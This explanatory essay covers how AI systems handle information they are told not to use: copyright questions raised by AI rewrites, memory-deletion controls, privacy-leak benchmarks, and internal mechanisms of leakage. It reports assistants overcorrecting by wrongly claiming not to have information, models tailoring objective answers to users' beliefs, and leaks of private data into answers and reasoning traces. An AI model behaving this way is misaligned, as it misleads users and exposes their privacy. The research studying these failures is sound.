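No court appears to have decided whether a model's training counts as access by the person who uses the model. The chardet dispute is unlikely to settle this question, because Blanchard had read the old code himself. The question matters more for a programmer who has never heard of the original and receives a close copy from a model. If training counts as access, that programmer can't easily claim to have created the code independently. If it doesn't, a company could have a model read the original instead of a person, and so avoid the evidence of access that a person would leave. Courts can infer access when two works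 are too similar for coincidence, so a verbatim copy would probably create legal risk under either rule.

### What the Copilot ruling decided

On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a case that programmers had brought against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. The programmers had published code under licenses that generally require copies to include the author's name and the license. Copilot's training data included all public repositories on GitHub, and the programmers alleged that Copilot could reproduce their code without the name or the license.

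The appeal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) concerned the programmers' claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, under certain conditions. They did not rely on an ordinary claim of copyright infringement, and their two other remaining claims, for breach of contract, were not part of the appeal. The court, in an opinion by Miller, rejected the DMCA claim because Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

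The programmers also argued that the companies had broken the law by what they did with the code when they put it into the model. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they hadn't given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it.

In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision as a refusal to turn a narrow rule into a new source of liability. Mullin was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case. The decision makes one kind of claim over missing names and licenses harder to bring, but the court did not decide whether near-verbatim output infringes copyright, whether training counts as access, or whether a rewrite such as chardet derives from the original.

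An AI rewrite raises another legal problem about the new program's own license. FSFE explains that in the United States and most of the European Union, only a person can be an author, and that prompts alone don't make someone the author of a model's output. Code without a human author is in the public domain, so nobody can attach license terms to it. Blanchard later switched chardet from the MIT License to 0BSD, which imposes practically no conditions, partly to avoid this question. A company that rewrites a program to sell it has more to lose, because competitors could be free to copy any parts that a model wrote by itself.

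### Is different code enough?

Several people with long experience of open-source licensing think an AI rewrite can be legally acceptable if it retains little of the original code. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, advised against rejecting AI-written programs over legal risk if someone has verified that they have little in common with other works. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7 to use that license, because nobody had identified protected material surviving from earlier versions. Willison quotes Fontana and leans toward his view, but finds the arguments on both sides credible.

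The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun takes a position closer to the middle. He wants courts to consider more than the text and ask whether the new program keeps the old one's architecture, but he concedes that a new architecture could allow a new license. His test addresses Corbet's point about translation better than a similarity score does, because a translation would fail it.

Pilgrim argues that exposure to the old code is itself the problem. This seems too strong as a statement of copyright law, since it would keep experienced programmers from ever writing a competing program in their own field. It makes more sense as a demand about proof. A clean room lets the rewriter show where the new code came from. Without one, the original author has to search a large program for protected material that a model may have made hard to recognize, and hiring lawyers to argue about it is expensive. AI makes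 this imbalance worse by reducing a rewrite to a few days' work. Corbet warns that if telling a model to rewrite a program is enough to remove its license, licenses that require people to keep sharing their changes have poor prospects.

Part of the anger over chardet was about Blanchard keeping the name, not about what Claude knew. As a result, his version replaced Pilgrim's for everyone who updated. Corbet thinks a new library called something like "detectchar" would have attracted much less attention. Blanchard considered a new name, but kept the old one so that existing users would get a faster and more accurate library without having to switch.

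The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, is preparing an analysis of the case. Bradley Kuhn, who leads that work, expects it to take a long time and advises anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime.

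## Can a person have an AI system leave their private information unused?

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has a lung disease, then writes "forget I said that". She could be asking for any of four things.

| Request | What the system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Don't tell others | Keep the illness out of messages and forms that other people will see |
| Don't let it shape my answers | Answer as if she had never mentioned it |
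| Delete it from your memory | Remove every stored copy, and anything else that gives it away |
| Remove it from the model | Change the weights, if a model has learned it in training |

Keeping the illness from others restricts disclosure, while keeping it out of her own answers restricts use and amounts to the non-use standard.

### A trip to Peru

The woman now asks for a ten-day itinerary in Peru. Most itineraries include Cusco, which is about 3,400 metres above sea level and can be dangerous for someone with damaged lungs. The assistant could respond in several ways:

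- It writes, "With your lung disease, I'd skip Cusco." This discloses the illness, though only to her.
- It plans ten days on the coast and doesn't say why. This is silent use.
- It includes Cusco, with the advice about altitude that it would give anyone. This is non-use.
- It includes Cusco but leaves out the usual advice, because altitude seems too close to the forbidden subject. This is overcorrection.

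She might want the system to use the information without mentioning it. If she wrote "forget I said that" because her family can see the screen, a coastal trip protects her health and keeps her secret. But if she has recovered, or was describing her mother's illness, she misses Cusco for no reason and can't correct the assumption because she can't see it. Silent use can also reveal the information to other people who receive the result, such as a hotel that gets a request for oxygen in the room and can guess why.

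The assistant could ask her what she meant. It could also tell everyone who plans to visit Cusco that people with heart or lung conditions should see a doctor first. She would then get the warning she needs without the assistant using her private information.

### What the products offer

The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude save details from conversations and add them to the context of later ones. The details are stored as text outside the model, so saving or deleting one doesn't change the model's weights.

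ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can also tell ChatGPT not to use the information. OpenAI describes both as ways to ask ChatGPT not to mention something, but a model can use a fact without mentioning it. Some answers list sources below them, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

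Deleting the information takes more work. The woman would have to delete the saved memory and the chat in which she first mentioned her illness, then remove mentions of it from the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as email. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Claude doesn't save health information to memory by default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users who allow this can read and delete individual entries, or tell Claude to forget something. The change takes effect in the next conversation, so if the woman asks about Peru in the same chat, her illness is still in the context. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories Claude saved from it. Users can also pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops Claude from using any of them.

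For the trip to Peru, the simplest solution is to start a new chat without the information. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" setting that leaves out existing memories, though OpenAI makes an exception for limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations.

These controls don't affect what a model has already learned in training. OpenAI may train models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns this off in settings. By default, it doesn't train on data from business accounts.

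### Why deleted facts come back

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini bringing up facts that a user had tried to remove. In Copilot, the user deleted a fact from the saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact was still in the chat history. In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the assistant's other replies still revealed where the user lived. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

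Deleting every message that states a fact isn't enough, because the assistant may have relied on it in later replies. If it recommended a lung clinic, the recommendation hints at the woman's illness even after her own message is gone. Ohrimenko therefore defines everything that depends on a message *m* as

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \;\cup \bigcup_{m'\,:\,m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

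This set contains the message itself, every reply the assistant wrote with that message in its context, every reply written with one of those replies in its context, and so on. Deleting the whole set leaves only replies written without the fact. But if an assistant always reads the entire conversation, deleting the first message means deleting every reply after it. To avoid this, Ohrimenko's system gives the model only the relevant earlier messages and records which ones it used for each reply.

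Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on a larger scale in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*. They ran six memory systems, as well as models that read the whole history, on invented conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation also had a version without the requests, so a system couldn't pass by never having stored the fact. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact even under trick questions, remember unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar ones. The best result was two of the 135 requests, or 1.5%.

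That standard is strict, because a single wrong answer counts as failing the whole request. But many systems also failed at the basic task. A system called Mem0, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, correctly treated the fact as forgotten in only 8.5% of its answers to direct questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which read the whole history, did so in 53.6%, but it correctly answered only 46% of questions about facts nobody had asked it to forget. In most of those failures, it said it didn't have the information, an overcorrection that would make an assistant frustrating to use.

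### Contextual integrity

The woman doesn't want her illness hidden from everyone. Her doctor needs to know about it, and a travel insurer may be entitled to ask. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from, a theory she called contextual integrity.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes such a flow by its sender, its subject (the person the information is about), its recipient, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. When the woman tells her doctor about her lungs to get treatment, she is both the sender and the subject, and the doctor is the recipient. If the doctor then tells her employer, the information is the same, but the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

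The theory explains why an instruction like "never mention my illness" is often too broad. It also gives a reason to object when an AI system uses private information without mentioning it. If a detail that someone gave for medical advice shapes a job application, it has arguably left its original setting, even if nobody else reads it.

Ebead and colleagues had models play people holding private information and people asking for it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder always shared the information when the rightful recipient needed it, and always withheld it when there was no need and the asker had no relevant role. The holder did worse when the need was real but the wrong person asked, such as when a student was due a refund and a classmate asked for the bank details.

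### How often assistants share too much

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each. Models had to write messages on these people's behalf, such as a loan application or a request for a medical appointment. Each detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another.

| Model | Details wrongly revealed at least once | Necessary details included |
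|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Each model wrote every message five times, and the middle column counts a detail as revealed if it appeared in any version, so it doesn't give the risk in a single message. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, it wrongly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after forty. If each message has an independent probability *p* of revealing a detail, the chance that at least one of *n* messages reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 1% risk per message becomes 63% over 100 messages. The cumulative risk is more relevant to someone who uses an assistant for years, because a disclosure can't be taken back.

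Models often identified the relevant subject but included too much detail about it. In a message to an employer's benefits office, one model appropriately mentioned a divorce but also gave the court case number.

Instructions mostly reduced one kind of failure in GPT-5 while increasing another. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told it to put privacy first, it revealed less of what it should have withheld but also less of what the task required. An instruction that stressed completing the task had the opposite effect. Reasoning was more promising, because it reduced a Qwen model's wrongful disclosures with little loss of necessary information. Training may also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), which also used the *CIMemories* test, training reduced a small model's violations from about 26% to below 5%.

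The test has weaknesses. It used GPT-5, one of the models being tested, to label which details were appropriate to share. It counted a detail as revealed only if the message stated it in full, so it missed hints. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the published data lack many of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

*HEAMS* (2026) includes a comparison with an assistant that has no memories. The assistants handled 729 tasks, each with some details they were allowed to share and some they weren't.

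| Assistant | Forbidden details revealed | Allowed details included | Helpful responses with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memories | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| All memories in the context | 50.8% | 96.5% | 29.1% |
| MilaMem, a memory system | 35.3% | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what is necessary | 16.7% | 57.5% | 46.0% |

The assistant with every memory about the user in its context gave slightly fewer responses that were both helpful and free of leaks than the assistant with no memories. Restricting recall to what was necessary helped considerably, but the assistant still disclosed forbidden information about fourteen times as often as it did without memories.

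### When memories shape unrelated answers

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's memories of a user affected its answers to that user's own questions, rather than whether it disclosed them in messages to other people. In each of 200 cases, the assistant had memories from one part of the user's life and received a question about another. Across eighteen models, the median failure rate was 53%, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model.

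These figures greatly overstate how often memories inappropriately influence responses in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases likely to provoke failure, and counted a case as failed if any of three responses showed clear inappropriate influence. When they replaced the memories with ones taken at random from other cases, failures fell by a factor of two to twelve. However, another model judged each response by reading it, so it could easily have missed uses of a memory that weren't visible in the text.

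In another 200 cases, the question called for an objective answer but the memories included the user's beliefs or identity. The median model adjusted its answer to suit them 97.8% of the time. In such cases, the user may never have asked the assistant to ignore anything, and may not notice the adjustment.

A model that uses memories less may also miss useful ones. GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of a relevant memory in 23% of the cases that needed one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2% of them, but irrelevant memories intruded in 18% of cases. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced intrusions but also suppressed useful memories. A more detailed instruction to sort memories by relevance achieved a better balance.

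Keeping memories out of the context also led to relevant memories going unused when the filter was crude. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, the average rate of intrusions fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate of failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97%.

### Private details in reasoning traces

An assistant can keep a secret out of its answer but still write it in its reasoning trace. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave models a confidential detail and a password. They instructed the models to reveal the detail only to users who supplied the password, and never to reveal the password. When users asked without the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers leaked neither, but the summaries of its reasoning contained the password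 69.2% of the time and the detail 30.8% of the time.

Whether this is disclosure depends on who can read the trace. A model has to consider the password to check whether the user has supplied it, so writing it in a hidden trace may be harmless. But Gemini's developer made these summaries available to anyone building on the model, who could show them to users.

Telling models to keep private details out of their reasoning hardly works. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave eight open reasoning models personal profiles and told them to reason with placeholders instead of the real data. Between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces contained private data anyway, and at most 5.4% contained a placeholder. About 5.6% of final answers also contained parts of the reasoning.

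When Green and colleagues made three models reason six times as long, the share of answers that kept private data safe rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12. The models also tended to withhold more of what they should have shared. Replacing private data in the trace before the model answered made answers about 3 points more private on average, but about 8 points less useful.

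Reasoning traces can also contain conclusions that the user never stated. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents that could infer sensitive information by combining separate details. Turning on reasoning reduced leaks in final answers only from 89.4% to 81.4%, and some traces contained a sensitive conclusion that the answer left out.

### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights that partly match the four requests:

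- A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. If the woman's illness was saved to personalize her answers, the company can't simply reuse it for advertising.
- People can object to some uses of their data. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests, and it must always stop using the data for direct marketing.
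- In some situations, such as a dispute about whether data are accurate, people can have a company store the data but hardly use them otherwise. This is the closest the law comes to "keep it, but don't use it".
- People can have data erased when, for example, the company no longer needs them or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

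Health data have extra protection, and a company often needs explicit consent to use them.

These rights are fairly simple to apply to a memory feature, because the company can find the stored text and delete it. But other legal duties can interfere. In 2025, an American court hearing a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

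People's data rights are harder to apply to a model's weights, partly because regulators disagree about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said the question has to be decided case by case. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The Board also said that regulators could order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

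Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. One of its conditions for lifting the block was that OpenAI let people have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure but said it could not yet correct the errors.

### Suppressing an answer and erasing data

A company that can't remove a fact from a model can still block answers that contain it. In 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could filter answers about him but couldn't block the date without blocking everything else about him.

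A filter can stop a model from disclosing private information without stopping the model from using it. If a model has learned that someone was once bankrupt, blocking any mention of the bankruptcy doesn't prevent it from lowering the model's assessment of that person's business plan. A differently worded question may also get past the filter. The filter usually has to store a person's name to recognize it, so suppression can require keeping more data about a person who asked for less to be kept.

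European law accepts suppression in some cases. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that Google could be required to remove links from search results for a person's name, even if the linked page lawfully stayed online. A search engine can remove a particular link from particular results, but a fact in a model's weights can affect answers to questions that never mention the person.

If a model runs only on a company's own servers, a good filter may prevent most of the harm a person is worried about. The filter offers much less protection once the company has published the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

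## Why is it hard for a language model to leave knowledge unused?

An instruction not to use a fact has to change how the model arrives at its answer, whereas a filter acts on an answer the model has already written. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, about thirty in a small model. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward networks add associations learned in training, such as the one between France and Paris. Each layer adds its results to a running total at each position in the text, and the total at the last position determines how probable each next word is. This design has no built-in way to turn off a single fact. To comply, the model must have learned to keep the fact out of the total or to cancel its effect.

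### Avoiding a concept means processing it

A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives has to process the word "knives" to obey. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether a forbidden concept stays active inside the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with or without an instruction not to mention a white bear, and did the same for 16 other concepts. They then looked for the concepts in the model's internal activity using simple classifiers called probes.

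The instruction stopped the model from using the forbidden words, but the probes detected the concept much more strongly than when the prompt didn't mention it. The text was also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. For example, when the instruction forbade mentioning self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

Some of this is unsurprising, because the forbidden words were in the prompt, where a probe can detect them. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test whether altering the internal activity would change the text, so the lingering concept may accompany the shift in meaning without causing it. They also mostly did not find the ironic effect seen in people, since asking for a concept generally left a stronger trace than forbidding it.

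*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports an ironic effect, in which forbidding a word makes it more likely, in most of the nine models tested. But its main measure compares a word's probability soon after "do not mention X" with its probability after a long stretch of other text. A word that has just appeared is often likely to appear again, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forbidding it.

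A better test is to ask the same question with and without the prohibition. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as one asking for the capital of France, and forbade the obvious answer. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of responses when the word's probability without the prohibition was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. Naming the word in the instruction raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In most failures, however, the instruction lowered the probability too little.

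Rana also found that attention to the forbidden word doesn't explain these failures. The model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The two groups diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward networks pushed toward the forbidden word in both groups, but they pushed harder in failures, where attention also pushed against it less.

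### The intrusion pathway

Text can affect an answer even when it has nothing to do with the question. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, placed "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" and found that the model's score for "Berlin" fell. They traced the interference through several small open models:

1. Feed-forward networks add associations to "Computers" as well as to "Germany". What the model knows about Germany stays intact.
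2. Some attention heads copy content from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Other heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, shift part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. They then promote words related to computers and add less support for "Berlin".

"Berlin" loses support mainly because these heads draw less information from the question, not because the sentence about computers counts against it. Each head has a fixed total of attention, so attending more to one sentence leaves less for the others. The intrusion heads also attend to the irrelevant sentence directly, without depending on the copies made in the second step.

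Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of these intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the irrelevant text. On four tests of reading and mathematics, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. But information a model is told not to use is usually relevant, so a leaked answer probably reaches the output through the heads that make helpful text useful. The study found that these are largely different from the intrusion heads, so blocking the intrusion heads might do little to stop a model from using a leaked answer.

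Anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on an estimate, does not have a fixed location in models either. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used ten questions and traced it to the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used 100 questions and found the strongest pathways in the earlier layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen. Within each model, about two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high numbers, which suggests that irrelevant numbers affect estimates through a general route.

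Holtzman and West suspect that attention also explains why secret words leak into stories, because a model has to attend to a word to avoid it. As evidence, they report that leakage increased for all five models they tested when they moved the secret from the developer's instructions to the user's message. For DeepSeek, the reader's accuracy in guessing the secret rose from 78% to 94%. They also note that in 75 stories written with a decoy word, a reader guessed the secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both in the same story. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there would be about a 19% chance of no overlap even if the two kinds of guess were unrelated.

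Models told to "use only information from before 2023" still draw on later events that they learned about in training. The instruction doesn't mention any of those events, so attention to a forbidden word can't explain every leak.

### Facts without dates

A model learns by predicting text, and each prediction slightly adjusts a vast number of weights that also store other facts, so its knowledge isn't kept as separate records marked with sources and dates. A model may learn when an event happened, but the date is just another fact, and nothing makes the model check it each time the event affects an answer.

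Suppose someone asks a model to list Silicon Valley Bank's main risks as of January 2023, two months before it collapsed. A model that learned about the collapse also learned its causes. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. These facts were public in January, so a list that begins with them contains nothing from after that month, but few people gave them that much weight before the collapse.

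The collapse also changed related beliefs, such as how quickly customers can empty a bank online and how likely similar banks are to fail. A model could avoid mentioning the collapse and still rank the risks in the order the collapse made obvious. To meet the non-use standard, it would have to give each risk the weight it seemed to deserve in January. The training data include articles from that time, but the model doesn't keep a separate version of its beliefs from before the collapse.

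Rana's results give this explanation some indirect support. The feed-forward networks pushed toward "Paris" with or without the prohibition, and the prohibition failed more often when the model associated the word more strongly with the question. But suppressing one word is much simpler than undoing a change in beliefs about a bank, and Rana did not test anything like that.

The way models store facts in their weights doesn't explain why they leak information from a prompt, where the forbidden information may be in a sentence of its own. It also doesn't explain why rewording an instruction can reduce leakage, since rewording doesn't change the weights.

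### What training rewards

Developers mostly train models to produce answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Suppose a model is told to forecast a past event without using its knowledge that the event happened, and a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given it a 40% chance. A model that complied by saying 40% would get a worse Brier score than one that ignored the instruction and said 100%. Training on past questions with this score would therefore discourage compliance. To reward compliance, developers would need to know what a system that didn't know the outcome would have said.

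The effect of training is easier to see in a simpler conflict. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models to answer every question in a certain way, such as always writing "USA". They then inserted up to 50 earlier exchanges in which the model appeared to have written "EU" instead, and checked what it wrote next.

On tasks with a fixed answer like this, average compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the thirteen models complied 50% of the time or less after a single contrary answer. When the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation into Russian instead of French, compliance ranged from 4% to 70%.

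All of these models can easily write "USA", so the range probably has more to do with training than with ability. Camassa and Shiller compared versions of OLMo from three stages of its training. Compliance improved most in the stage that trained the model on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Compliance also depends on what a model has learned to say. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to repeat statements such as "The earth is round", but only 6% of instructions to repeat their opposites.

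The results show that the same simple instruction can be followed almost always by one model and have almost no effect on another. They don't show how well either model would ignore a leaked answer, because the main instruction didn't tell models to ignore the inserted answers, and a model could reasonably have concluded that the user had come to accept "EU".

Training a model to follow instructions in general doesn't necessarily make it better at disregarding information. Owusu and colleagues compared Qwen before and after such training, using prompts that mentioned an irrelevant number from a slot machine. A high number shifted the original model's estimate by about 13% of the range of possible answers, and the trained model's by about 20%. However, the researchers did not tell either version to ignore the number.

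Training can't be the whole explanation, because Rana gave the same model the same instruction throughout and the outcome still depended on the question.

### Knowing how much to subtract

Even a model trained to comply would need to measure how much a fact had affected its answer. In the earlier example of the interest rate cut, the leaking model would have had to subtract exactly 15 percentage points, but it had no record of the answer it would have given without the fact. Rana could measure the effect of an instruction only by running the model with and without it, and a model writing a single answer can't make that comparison. This may be why some models overcorrect, since they have to adjust their answers without a measure of the fact's influence.

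Some evidence suggests that models judge their own susceptibility poorly. Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the inserted pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting "the pattern" would have been right about 73% of the time, because most models usually followed it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in only 14% of cases but followed it in 93%.

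Asking models to predict whether they would obey also changed how some of them behaved. GPT-5.2's compliance rose by 23 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 27. Predicting obedience is easier than estimating how much a fact has changed a forecast, so these results may understate the problem.

Poor self-knowledge matters less when the task has a clear rule. A model can write "USA" without knowing how strongly the "EU" answers influenced it.

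Jurors told to disregard evidence have some of the same difficulties, but they may also decide that true evidence ought to count, whereas a model can fail to follow the instruction without such an objection.

### Does greater capability help?

The evidence on model size points in both directions.

| Study | What it measured | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Questions on which an anchor clearly shifted the answer | Qwen2.5-0.5B: 60.5% | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning: 22.0% |
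| Holtzman and West | Reader matched the secret word to the right story | Gemma 3 4B: 59% | Gemma 3 27B: 83–84% |
| Camassa and Shiller | Compliance on tasks with a fixed answer | Gemma 3 12B: 26% | Gemma 3 27B: 8% |
| Camassa and Shiller | Compliance on tasks with a full response | Gemma 3 12B: 32% | Gemma 3 27B: 38% |

Larger models seem better at resisting false information in the prompt. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added false hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "the correct answer is A" when it was B. In all four model families, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy. It also made good use of correct hints, so it wasn't simply ignoring the prompt. In three of the four families, the larger model was better at following an instruction to choose a wrong answer.

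In that last task, as in some of the tests with prompted cutoffs, a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. Greater knowledge therefore makes this kind of compliance easier, but it doesn't bring the model any closer to leaving what it knows unused.

A model's confidence may matter as much as its knowledge. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which confident models resisted anchors and less confident models were swayed by them, whether or not their own answers were accurate. This could explain some of the improvement in Huang and colleagues' results, since larger models may be more confident in their own estimates. Confidence would not help a model ignore a true fact that it has good reason to believe.

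Even capable models can be influenced by a hint they have been told to disregard. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an early test of such instructions, reports that telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore anchors presented as expert opinion did not effectively reduce the anchors' influence.

Subtle leakage may get worse as models become more capable, because a stronger model connects a fact with more of what it writes. Holtzman and West's results fit this, but if each model read its own stories, as in their main experiment, the smaller models may also have been worse at detecting leaks. Detection does depend on which model reads the stories. Claude Opus 4.6 matched words to DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

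Reasoning helps with some of these tasks, as it did with the causal questions about past events. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, turning reasoning on raised Hermes-4 70B's compliance on fixed answers from 2% to 68%, and GPT-5.2's on full responses from 57% to 92%. But Hermes sometimes concluded in its reasoning that it should follow the instruction, then wrote the forbidden answer.

Capability therefore seems to help most when a model can identify and check the right response, and least when it has to imagine what it would have thought without knowing a true and useful fact. This conclusion is tentative because it draws on different experiments with different models. Also, most studies of models' internal workings used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama models of that size didn't measurably leak secrets into their stories, so the mechanisms found in small models may not be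 the ones that matter most in large ones.

### Unable, or not trained to?

Models sometimes fail to comply when they clearly could. Hermes could write "USA" without reasoning, but usually didn't. The case of Rana's model is less clear. On the prompts where the forbidden word was most natural, its top answer avoided the word 465 times and used it 438 times. The model has a way to suppress a word, but it works only on some prompts.

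A model is more likely to be truly unable to reproduce the probability that a forecaster without the knowledge would give, though it might learn to estimate this if developers trained it on enough examples. When the information is in the prompt, developers could create these examples by deleting it, running the model again and using the new answer as the target.

Training a model not to use knowledge in its weights would require example responses from a model that never learned it. An older model could provide them, but it would usually be less capable too, so the newer model might learn to copy its mistakes as well as its ignorance.

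## How can anyone check that the knowledge was not used?

A single answer rarely shows whether a model used barred information. Suppose a model that uses the information always gives the answer it points to, and a model without the information gives that answer 30% of the time. If use and non-use were equally likely beforehand, seeing that answer once raises the probability of use to 77%. An exact date that a model without the information would guess once in 365 tries is much stronger evidence, and would raise the probability to 99.7%. Most answers are closer to the first case, so checking for use takes many answers or access to something other than the answers.

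| Check | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with an ignorant system | A way to remove the information, or a model that never had it | Effects too small for the sample |
| Reverse the information | Control of the prompt | Effects that are the same for both versions |
| Plant a marker | Control of the source before the model sees it | Any use that doesn't repeat the marker |
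| Measure similarity | The output and the original | Influence that leaves little resemblance |
| Read the reasoning or ask the model | The reasoning trace, or a conversation with the model | Any use the model doesn't report |
| Probe internal activity | The weights and labeled examples | Cases unlike the examples |

### Comparing with an ignorant system

Only this comparison tests the non-use standard directly. Suppose an ignorant model gets 30% of 200 questions right. A second model, which has the barred information and an instruction not to use it, gets 42%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance, is

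$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

The 12-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors. Without a leak, chance would produce a gap this large in the second model's favor less than 1% of the time. The size of the leak is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points.

Giving both models the same questions usually makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the instructed model got 34 questions right that the ignorant model got wrong, and the reverse was true for 10 questions. The scores could still be 42% and 30%, but the difference would now be about 3.6 standard errors, because questions on which the models agree no longer add noise.

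Finding no difference is much weaker evidence. If both models scored 30% on separate sets of 200 questions, the result would still be compatible with a leak of up to 7.5 points. A test of that size would detect a real 5-point leak only about 28% of the time. Someone who wants to show that a model doesn't leak has to decide in advance how much leakage is tolerable, then collect enough data to rule out more than that. With a tolerance of 5 points and a base rate of 30%, the number of questions needed in each group is

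$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}040$$

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing a model that leaks 5 points. The 0.842 gives a model that doesn't leak at all an 80% chance of passing. A tolerance of 1 point would require about 26,000 questions per group. Equal totals can also hide leakage on some questions and overcorrection on others.

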